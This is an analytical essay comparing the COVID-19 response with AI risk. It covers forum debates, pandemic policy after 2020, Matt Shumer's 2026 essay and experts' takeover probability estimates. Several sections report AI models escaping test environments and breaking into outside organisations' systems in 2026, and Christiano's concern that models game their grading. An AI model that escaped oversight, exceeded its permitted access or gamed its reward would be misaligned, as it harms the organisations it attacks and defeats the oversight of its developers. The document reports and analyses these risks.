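She observed that there was still no consensus on the danger in March 2020, when people were calling the virus "overblown". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before most people agreed, and so risked being accused of overreacting, while those who dismissed the danger seemed prudent. She expected the same with AI, where people might dismiss each advance as not real AI and agree on the danger only when it was too late to act.

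She saw no clear reason to think a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. She called the post "fairly speculative" and said in the discussion below it that the pandemic had only slightly changed her view of the risk from AI. After the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, she added that Canada and the United Kingdom had banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home, but that governments in general had reacted faster than they did to the original virus. The faster response gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least against dangers like those they have already met.

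### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend), thought the response to COVID-19 had been poor but gave three reasons for considering it a weak guide to AI.

He argued first that the pandemic had created many problems that nobody had recent experience with, such as the collapse of supply chains. With AI, he expected the effects of a failure to become much worse as systems grew more powerful, but the causes to stay much the same, so researchers could study those causes in weaker systems.

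His second objection was that institutions would have years to respond in a slow AI takeoff. Most had acted on COVID-19 within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus. He admitted, however, that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes governments hurry.

Finally, he thought Krakovna was comparing the wrong stages. Researchers hope to prevent dangerous AI from ever running, not to notice it and then mobilise against it. The equivalent for a pandemic would be the steps people could have taken before anyone had heard of COVID-19, and he wanted to judge those steps by what people knew then.

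Another forum member was astonished that anyone could expect fewer new problems from AI than from a virus, and listed failures in 2020 on problems that were not new. The member said that American regulators had obstructed testing, hospitals had been slow to reuse protective equipment, health agencies had misled the public, and governments had delayed lockdowns for weeks when simple arithmetic showed they were needed. Shah conceded the point and edited his comment to say that institutions had failed even at known problems, so his first objection did not excuse them, but he kept his other two objections.

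The American record supports the concession. In August 2019, participants in the Crimson Contagion exercise foresaw shortages of masks and drugs that imports would not make up for. This problem, which Shah had offered as an example of a new one, was in a government report before the pandemic began.

The answer to the second objection depends on which period one counts. Governments took two months to respond to this virus, but by 2020 the United States still had not replaced the stockpiled masks it gave out in 2009. Another reader had told Krakovna that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, because the virus emerged within weeks. She replied that the response in 2020 was the right comparison for a takeoff lasting months, and that for a slow one people should look at how ready countries were before 2020. On that comparison, governments had more than ten years to prepare, as they might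 with AI, and most used the time badly.

The third objection holds up best. Krakovna pointed out that people can also prevent pandemics, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that this lowers the risk but said nobody could hope to eliminate it. AI systems exist only because companies build them, so in principle those companies can decline to run one. Whether they would depends on competition between companies and countries, about which the pandemic offers little evidence.

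### A strong reaction, but a late one

The June 2020 essay *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks, which threaten humanity as a whole) drew a more hopeful lesson. It agreed with Krakovna about planning, but noted that pessimists on the same forum had also been wrong, because they had underestimated how strongly people would react once the danger was plain. Wei Dai, who regularly wrote there about AI risk, had predicted on 1 March that 190 to 760 million people would die. British behavioural scientists had doubted that the public would obey a lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected.

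The essay attributes this to a dependable, short-term aversion to danger in governments and individuals, which does not help them plan but does slow an epidemic. In many places people began to stay at home before any order to do so. They went out more when cases fell and less when cases rose, which held the reproduction number close to 1 in much of the United States. The psychologist Stefan Schubert had called the forecaster's side of the same mistake "sleepwalk bias", the assumption that people will walk into a disaster without changing course.

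The death toll supports the essay, since WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths is about a ninth of Dai's lower figure, although vaccines account for part of the difference. Still, a late reaction only works if the danger grows slowly enough. The essay says the same measures would have stopped a virus that each patient passed to 1.5 or 2 others, but would have been hopeless against one that each patient passed to eight. It describes a hypothetical slow takeoff in which officials ignore a small group of worried researchers for years, then panic and ban AI development, either just in time or just too late.

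Readers objected that staying at home protected the person who did it, so people could slow the virus without agreeing to act together, whereas staying indoors does not protect anyone from a dangerous AI system, and a company that slows down alone may lose business. The essay does not answer this objection. Another reader argued that a late ban would gain little time, since researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

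### Nate Soares's test

Nate Soares was more pessimistic in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022). At the time he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless developers stop. In early 2021 he had urged members of the effective altruism movement to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, arguing that this was a practice run for AI. He reported that they had achieved "approximately nothing".

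His test case was gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more contagious or deadly to study it. He chose it because it should be easy to restrict. Public money pays for much of the work, only a few researchers want to do it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI, by contrast, has enormous economic interests behind it, and the argument that it could be catastrophic is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments would not restrict gain-of-function research after COVID-19, they would not restrict AI after a smaller disaster.

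Soares considered two answers. The first was that AI might need only modest help from governments, a view he said he did not really understand. The second was that the movement's advisers were young and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy with this, but asked why sensible voices would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

Other readers thought he was generalising from one failure. One of them listed cases in which governments had acted firmly, sometimes before any harm occurred:

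- Governments and companies repaired old software before 2000, when programs that stored years as two digits might have failed (the Y2K problem).
- The United States rebuilt its airport security and intelligence services after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
- From 1991 an American programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons.
- NASA searches the sky for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

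*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds the example of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in 1957. Americans had known about Soviet science before the launch without worrying much, but by 1959 the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled.

A defender of Soares replied that Soares had never claimed governments always fail. His view was that controlling AI is harder than anything governments have achieved, including everything on the list, so a plan that relies on them needs evidence that outsiders can make a government perform better than it ever has. COVID-19 had offered a rare chance to produce that evidence. The defender also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, on why nuclear weapons are a poor comparison. Uranium is hard to obtain and bombs do not earn money for their owners, whereas AI would grow more profitable up to an unknown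 point at which it became catastrophic.

The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend on the claim that AI is uniquely hard rather than on the pandemic. The pandemic adds little for people who already accept that claim, and people who reject it can read the record as mixed. The list also has a weakness that neither side discussed. Y2K had a fixed date, and no industry stood to lose from the search for asteroids. The response to 11 September was forceful, but it included the invasion of Iraq, the standard example of threat inflation, so a warning shot can produce strong action aimed at the wrong thing.

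### What governments did after 2020

Much more evidence is now available on Soares's 2022 premise, and he was largely right about spending. In March 2021 President Biden proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness over four years. Congress cut the sum during negotiations, and the law it passed in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, included none of it. One of Soares's readers, who had followed the negotiations, thought Congress dropped the money because so few voters were asking for it. In December 2022, however, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the second Trump administration left it with almost no staff.

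Governments abroad did somewhat more. In 2022 donors set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. It began with roughly $2 billion, although WHO and the World Bank had estimated that the world needed about $10 billion a year in additional international money. In 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations to add a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which gave the word "pandemic" some legal force for the first time.

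On 20 May 2025 governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement by consensus, a day after approving it in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Under its central provision, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, drug makers that used them would give WHO access to a fifth of the vaccines and medicines they produced in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex, which they planned to finish by May 2026 but did not. No country can ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

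The United States took no part in the final talks. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the country to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO lost its largest funder and cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. In March 2025 the US health department cancelled about $11 billion in grants to state and local health departments, though a judge blocked part of the cut. In August it ended 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on RNA vaccines, a technology that had produced a COVID-19 vaccine within a year in 2020.

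Gain-of-function research, the case that Soares chose, went differently. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order ending federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. The order also suspended such funding elsewhere until officials wrote a stricter policy. They had 120 days to write it and missed the deadline.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned against such experiments, welcomed the order and called it necessary. In *Caring, the problem within*, he says it took thirteen years of effort, starting in 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that he had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. He notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not done the same. He also expects governments to do little about AI, because so much money is at stake.

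The United States has therefore done more than "approximately nothing", but the order does not refute Soares. The next president can cancel it. The administration that issued it suspected a Chinese laboratory of starting the pandemic, and was cutting vaccine research and public health grants at the same time. Soares had half accepted the hope that more experienced advisers would help, but they played little part in the order.

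His test was also less clean than he supposed. Nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, so officials who believed in a natural origin did not see the pandemic as a warning about research. Minor accidents with an obvious cause had prompted more government action within months than the pandemic did in five years. In October 2014, a few months after CDC laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House began a three-year pause in funding for gain-of-function work on flu, SARS and MERS.

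### The AI incidents of 2026

A closer test of the argument came in July 2026, when the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. An essay published earlier that year had compared the state of AI to February 2020, and the disclosures gave officials a specific event to react to.

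The government first responded by questioning the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests* reports that House Democrats pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for answers in August. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that on 10 September Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. OpenAI's spokesman called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI, and said the company had published its findings and was strengthening its security.

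At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said of the incidents, "These are our warning shots." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, suggested strict liability, which does not require proof of intent or carelessness, where AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that Beijing would not pause if Americans did, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let AI agents operate without control.

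Krakovna had feared that people would call the danger overblown until it was too late. The hearing is at least partial evidence against that, since senators of both parties took the danger seriously before anyone had died of it, though they disagreed about the remedy.

The White House preferred voluntary measures. An order in June, before the disclosures, had asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. On 29 September the administration announced a second order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Constantin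 (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reports that in November the president's AI task force discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI. The law that supports such information sharing was due to expire the next month.

Incident reporting matters for the same reason that testing did in February 2020. A small number of known cases is not very reassuring when hardly anyone has to look for them. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the hearing, pointed out that nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

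Researchers have tried to predict which events would lead governments to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), whose authors want an immediate halt to developing more capable AI, proposes a list of conditions for such events. It cites COVID-19 as a case of enormous harm that did not lead to an adequate preventive response. The table applies most of these conditions to the July disclosures.

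| Condition | The incidents disclosed in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The event comes early enough to matter | Uncertain. Hobbhahn told senators that AI could fully automate AI research within two years |
| It makes a strong impression | Weak. Nobody died and the public lost no essential service |
| It happens suddenly | Yes |
| People trace it to AI | Yes. The companies said so themselves |
| It turns people against further development | Partly. Some politicians wanted a ban or a pause, and others feared losing to China |
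| A policy is ready to use | Yes in the European Union, much less so in the United States |

The incidents differ most from the pandemic, considered as a warning about laboratories, on the fourth condition. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attributes earlier failures to disagreement among experts about what was happening. In 2026 the companies, their critics and the senators all agreed on the basic facts.

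The last condition explains much of the difference between Washington and Brussels. Congress had passed no general law on AI. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards over three years, but ABC News notes that Congress did little about it, much as it had with Biden's $30 billion for pandemics. The European Union had already passed its AI Act, and the European Commission could enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August, within weeks of the disclosures. As with South Korea's laws after MERS, the officials who could do most were those who already had the legal powers.

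They still moved slowly. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry the first test of the rules. It was unclear whether the Act applied at all, since it exempts research and the models had escaped during tests. Lawyers raised this doubt in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act might still apply if the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their own internal research.

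By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations might open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still reading the replies.

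## The 2026 essay that compared AI with February 2020

On 10 February 2026, the American entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote that AI had reached the stage the coronavirus was at in February 2020. Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. He posted his essay, "Something Big Is Happening", on the social network X, which showed 76.5 million views within days, SFist (2026) reported. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read the whole essay must be far lower. Five months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

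*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) is a shortened version of an essay, printed by Fortune the day after the original appeared. In it, Shumer recalled that anyone stockpiling toilet paper in February 2020 had seemed odd, and that about three weeks later everything had changed. He thought people were now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

He warned mostly about jobs, and expected AI to do to law, finance, medicine, accounting and customer service what it had already done to programming, within one to five years. He repeated a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time, and wrote that nothing done on a computer was safe in the medium term. He mentioned AI-designed biological weapons and permanent surveillance states only briefly. He advised readers to pay $20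 a month for the best model, practise with it for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about new debt.

Most of his evidence came from his own work. He would describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours and come back to find it finished and tested. The managing partner of a large law firm had told him that AI was like having a team of associates on call. He also mentioned that software companies had just lost $1 trillion in market value in a week.

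The longer version also used measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need to do them. A model's score is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Nicolle Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, rejected the comparison with Covid but accepted that this length was doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The best models scored about five hours at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, they would reach about 16 hours after one year, 54 after two and 177 after three.

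The Cannon Online, an American opinion site, quotes Shumer's forecast that AI would work alone for days within a year, weeks within two and a month within three. This roughly matches the trend. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his forecast was on course.

### The objections, ten months later

A virus spreads on its own, but a company has to choose an AI system, pay for it, train its staff and answer for its mistakes. Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argued that markets, regulation, purchasing cycles, liability and inertia slow the technology's effects. Weeks noted that the bank Morgan Stanley took about two years to move an AI assistant from a pilot to its financial advisers. Weeks also cited a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56% of companies investing in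 AI saw no return and only 12% gained both revenue and savings. M.G. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, liked Shumer's essay but doubted that other industries would change as smoothly as programming.

The PwC survey could describe only earlier models, and Shumer himself had written that licensing and regulation would "buy time". Even so, this objection has held up well for jobs. The world changed in three weeks in 2020, but ten months after the essay nothing comparable had happened to office work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, by 2030. Yet Patel (2026) explained in November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that he thought it "totally wrong" to believe that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack some basic abilities to learn.

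But the objection applies only to harms that depend on customers. The models that broke into outside systems did so during the companies' own tests, where no customer's purchasing process could slow them down.

Others said that exponential growth always meets a limit. John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, pointed out that infections follow a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then flattens as the virus runs out of people. On such a curve the growth rate is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *r* is the starting rate, *N* the number so far and *K* the ceiling. When *N* is 1% of *K*, growth still runs at 99% of its starting rate, so early figures cannot show where the ceiling is. Coogan roughly estimated that the ceiling for AI, measured by the energy it might one day use, was 13 to 15 powers of ten away, which is too distant to offer reassurance about the next few years.

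AI had not slowed down by December either. Weeks had written in February that progress was hitting "physical walls" such as the supply of electricity and good data. In November METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Coogan was more convincing when he predicted that AI would affect daily life in a series of S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. He also noted that American employers had added 130,000 jobs in January, twice as many as economists expected. But the models that had alarmed Shumer came out on 5 February, so the jobs figure was no better a guide to the future than the early death counts that doctors had compared with flu.

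Pavón complained that the evidence was almost entirely personal, and Weeks that an AI executive is not a typical office worker. Both were right about Shumer's evidence. But first-hand reports are often all anyone has early on, as with Matthew Pottinger's calls to China in January 2020. His calls were about a virus that would infect people in Seattle as easily as in Wuhan, whereas success at programming carries over less reliably to other work. A model can run a program to see whether it works, but it can't test a legal argument or a diagnosis that way. By December, Shumer's account of programming was true for many developers, but he was still only forecasting the same for law and medicine.

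He also sells AI, invests in it, and used it to help edit the essay. He told readers to follow him on X for advice on which model to use, though the models he recommended were OpenAI's and Anthropic's. His financial interest is easier to show than its effect on the essay, as was the case with WHO's advisers in 2009. His motives matter little for his claims about programming, which anyone with $20 could check. They matter more for the forecast of one to five years, which nobody could check and which came from the heads of companies selling the models.

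A writer for The Cannon Online objected to the essay's tone, comparing it to the alarming articles of 2020, including some in which Italians told Americans that they had underestimated the virus. Those articles are poor examples of panic, because the Italians were right and New York's hospitals filled within weeks. The writer also held that the disease "wasn't nearly as bad as everyone predicted", but specialists' median forecasts for 2020 were usually too low.

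Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, also compared the essay to Chicken Little and thought such fear was pushing legislators to clamp down on AI. Both work with the Abundance Institute and favour laws that protect a right to use AI. Congress had not done so by December. Shumer mainly advised people to use AI more, so panic is an odd word for his advice.

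Fear of AI's effect on jobs can still do harm. In July, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted a web programming teacher whose new course was selling about a third as many copies as usual. The teacher thought AI was the main reason, partly because people wondered whether developers' jobs would exist in a few months. If those jobs survive, some people will have given up training for them because of a false alarm. Willison also quoted Richard Hipp, the creator of the SQLite database, on an earlier wave of automation that let a short specification replace much expensive programming. Hipp said that the job changed a little but programmers did not go away.

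### Warnings of catastrophe

In September 2026 the public argument moved from jobs to survival. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger said the chance that AI kills all humans was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported that he also said the danger did not come from present models.

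Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff many researchers use, gave the most detailed warning two months later, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continued as fast as possible, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development, which would lower the risk.

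One of his reasons is that companies train models by rewarding them for scoring well, which is not always the same as helping people. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano fears models are learning to game the grading.

His change of mind is better evidence than another warning from someone who had always been alarmed. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Patel that METR's finding was among the things that changed his mind, as were the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced within about a month.

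The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040.

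| Who | What might happen | When | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | Within thirty years | 10% to 20% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover, at full speed | Within three years | About 50% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | Within one year | About one in three |
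| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in September that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". The thirty-year period for his own figure comes from the British writer Andrew Doyle.

None of these people calls the risk small. Hubinger and Christiano think the harm is fairly likely, so anyone who accepts their estimates has reason to worry without relying on Nassim Taleb's argument about small risks of ruin.

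Erdil's 20% is also high for a sceptic. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Together, the two estimates imply about a 10% chance that people lose control before 2029. Erdil need not accept Christiano's estimate, since the debate was also about how well future AIs would treat people. But both debaters agreed that their own estimates were not far apart and that the world needed a plan either way.

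Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to putting numbers on the risk. He argued that journalists who hear "10%" from the head of a research team take it for an expert measurement, although nobody has data on AI extinction or a record of predicting it. He did not object to warning people about the dangers without giving a figure. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes a similar point and adds that many serious researchers put the figure far lower.

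Gold is right that these numbers are personal judgements, and the people who give them should say so every time. But leaving them out would make things worse, because "serious risk" could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand. Without figures, nobody would have noticed how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed.

### How far the comparison holds

By late January 2020, anyone could use the case counts to work out how fast cases were doubling and roughly when hospitals would fill. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete also give a doubling time. But outsiders can check less of the newest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up.

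Forecasting the harm from the coronavirus required the infection fatality rate as well as the doubling time. The AI counterpart to the fatality rate is the chance that a system more capable than people would turn against them, and nobody has measured it. Marc Lipsitch could work around an uncertain fatality rate by pointing to full hospitals. The closest evidence for AI is the break-ins of 2026, which show that models can escape tests but fall far short of showing that a takeover is likely.

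The dispute over AI will also take longer to settle than the one over COVID-19, where two weeks in March 2020 were enough to show who was wrong. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at 10% and another puts it at 1%. A year without a takeover would be 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second, so it would barely favour the sceptic.

Gold noted that epidemiologists in 2020 could draw on earlier outbreaks, populations to study and well-tested biology. Shumer's forecast about jobs does have precedents, but they mostly favour his critics. Weeks cited research that found electricity took fifty years to transform manufacturing and the internet took more than twenty to spread through the economy. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better, but hospitals still need radiologists.

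An AI takeover has no precedent, which is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of its probability. It is only a weak reason to think the probability is low, since nothing has a precedent the first time it happens. Precedents can also mislead, as SARS misled many American specialists in 2020.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing" because it came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A warning that a product could end the world does advertise its power. The Daily Wire accused the people spreading AI "hysteria" of serving a few at everyone else's expense.

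The motive is a poor fit for some of the people who gave warnings. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Hinton left Google in 2023. Hubinger told prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares that the company did not know how to control what it was trying to build, which was unlikely to encourage them to buy. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and on its safety committee. He says he speaks as a private citizen, and his proposals would slow OpenAI down.

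The companies have far more to gain from carrying on than from frightening people, just as the mayor of Milan had more to gain in February 2020 from keeping bars open than from closing them. Self-interest is therefore some reason to discount both sides, but it cannot show whether 10% is too high.

In February 2020 the cheap early steps were masks and tests. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon's warning for leaving out the most important thing, what people should do.

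Christiano has since answered that he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to twelve. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company slowed down later for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He admitted that few people share his view.

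Better security is the closest AI equivalent to a stockpile of masks. It would be worth paying for even if the risk of takeover were tiny, because it also protects companies from ordinary theft. The pause would be easy to reverse but could cost a great deal, and The Next Web notes the usual objection that a company that stops gives the lead to less cautious competitors.

Whether a pause is worth that cost depends heavily on the disputed probability of a takeover. Suppose that a takeover would kill half of all Americans, that preventing a death is worth $5 million, and that a pause would remove a tenth of the risk. The loss from a takeover would be $825 trillion. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should value the pause at $8.25 trillion, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should value it at $82.5 billion. If the pause cost $1 trillion, the first person would favor it and the second would oppose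 it, though both had calculated correctly.

### One dismissed warning that came true

Shumer's opening implies that people who dismiss warnings about AI are probably wrong, because people who dismissed the warnings of February 2020 as overblown were wrong. Weeks objected that this makes doubt feel like "dangerous denial". The inference is also a logical error, because people dismiss false warnings too.

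Suppose experts issue 100 warnings of disaster and five are true. If the public dismisses 80% of both the true and the false warnings, it dismisses four true ones and 76 false ones. A dismissed warning then has a 5% chance of being true, the same as any other. Dismissal would make a warning more likely to be true only if people dismissed true warnings more readily than false ones, and one example from 2020 cannot show that they do.

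False warnings are easy to forget. Guy McPherson, an American ecologist, predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who criticised the September warnings, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The American swine flu scare of 1976 was another false warning.

It is just as wrong to infer that a warning is false because an earlier one was. If Boris Johnson did think of the coronavirus as "the new swine flu", he made this mistake, since the mild outcome of one pandemic was no evidence that the next would be mild. The experience of 2020 supports a narrower conclusion, that a warning can be right even if it sounds extreme or most people are not worried.

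Using a past disaster to make a warning more credible is also risky for the person giving it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei says that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and he blames them for a backlash that left the subject polarised. Shumer's comparison implied a more sudden change than his readers had reason to expect. Anyone who took the three weeks of 2020 literally would have concluded by the summer that he was wrong, although AI was by then improving faster than it had in 2025.
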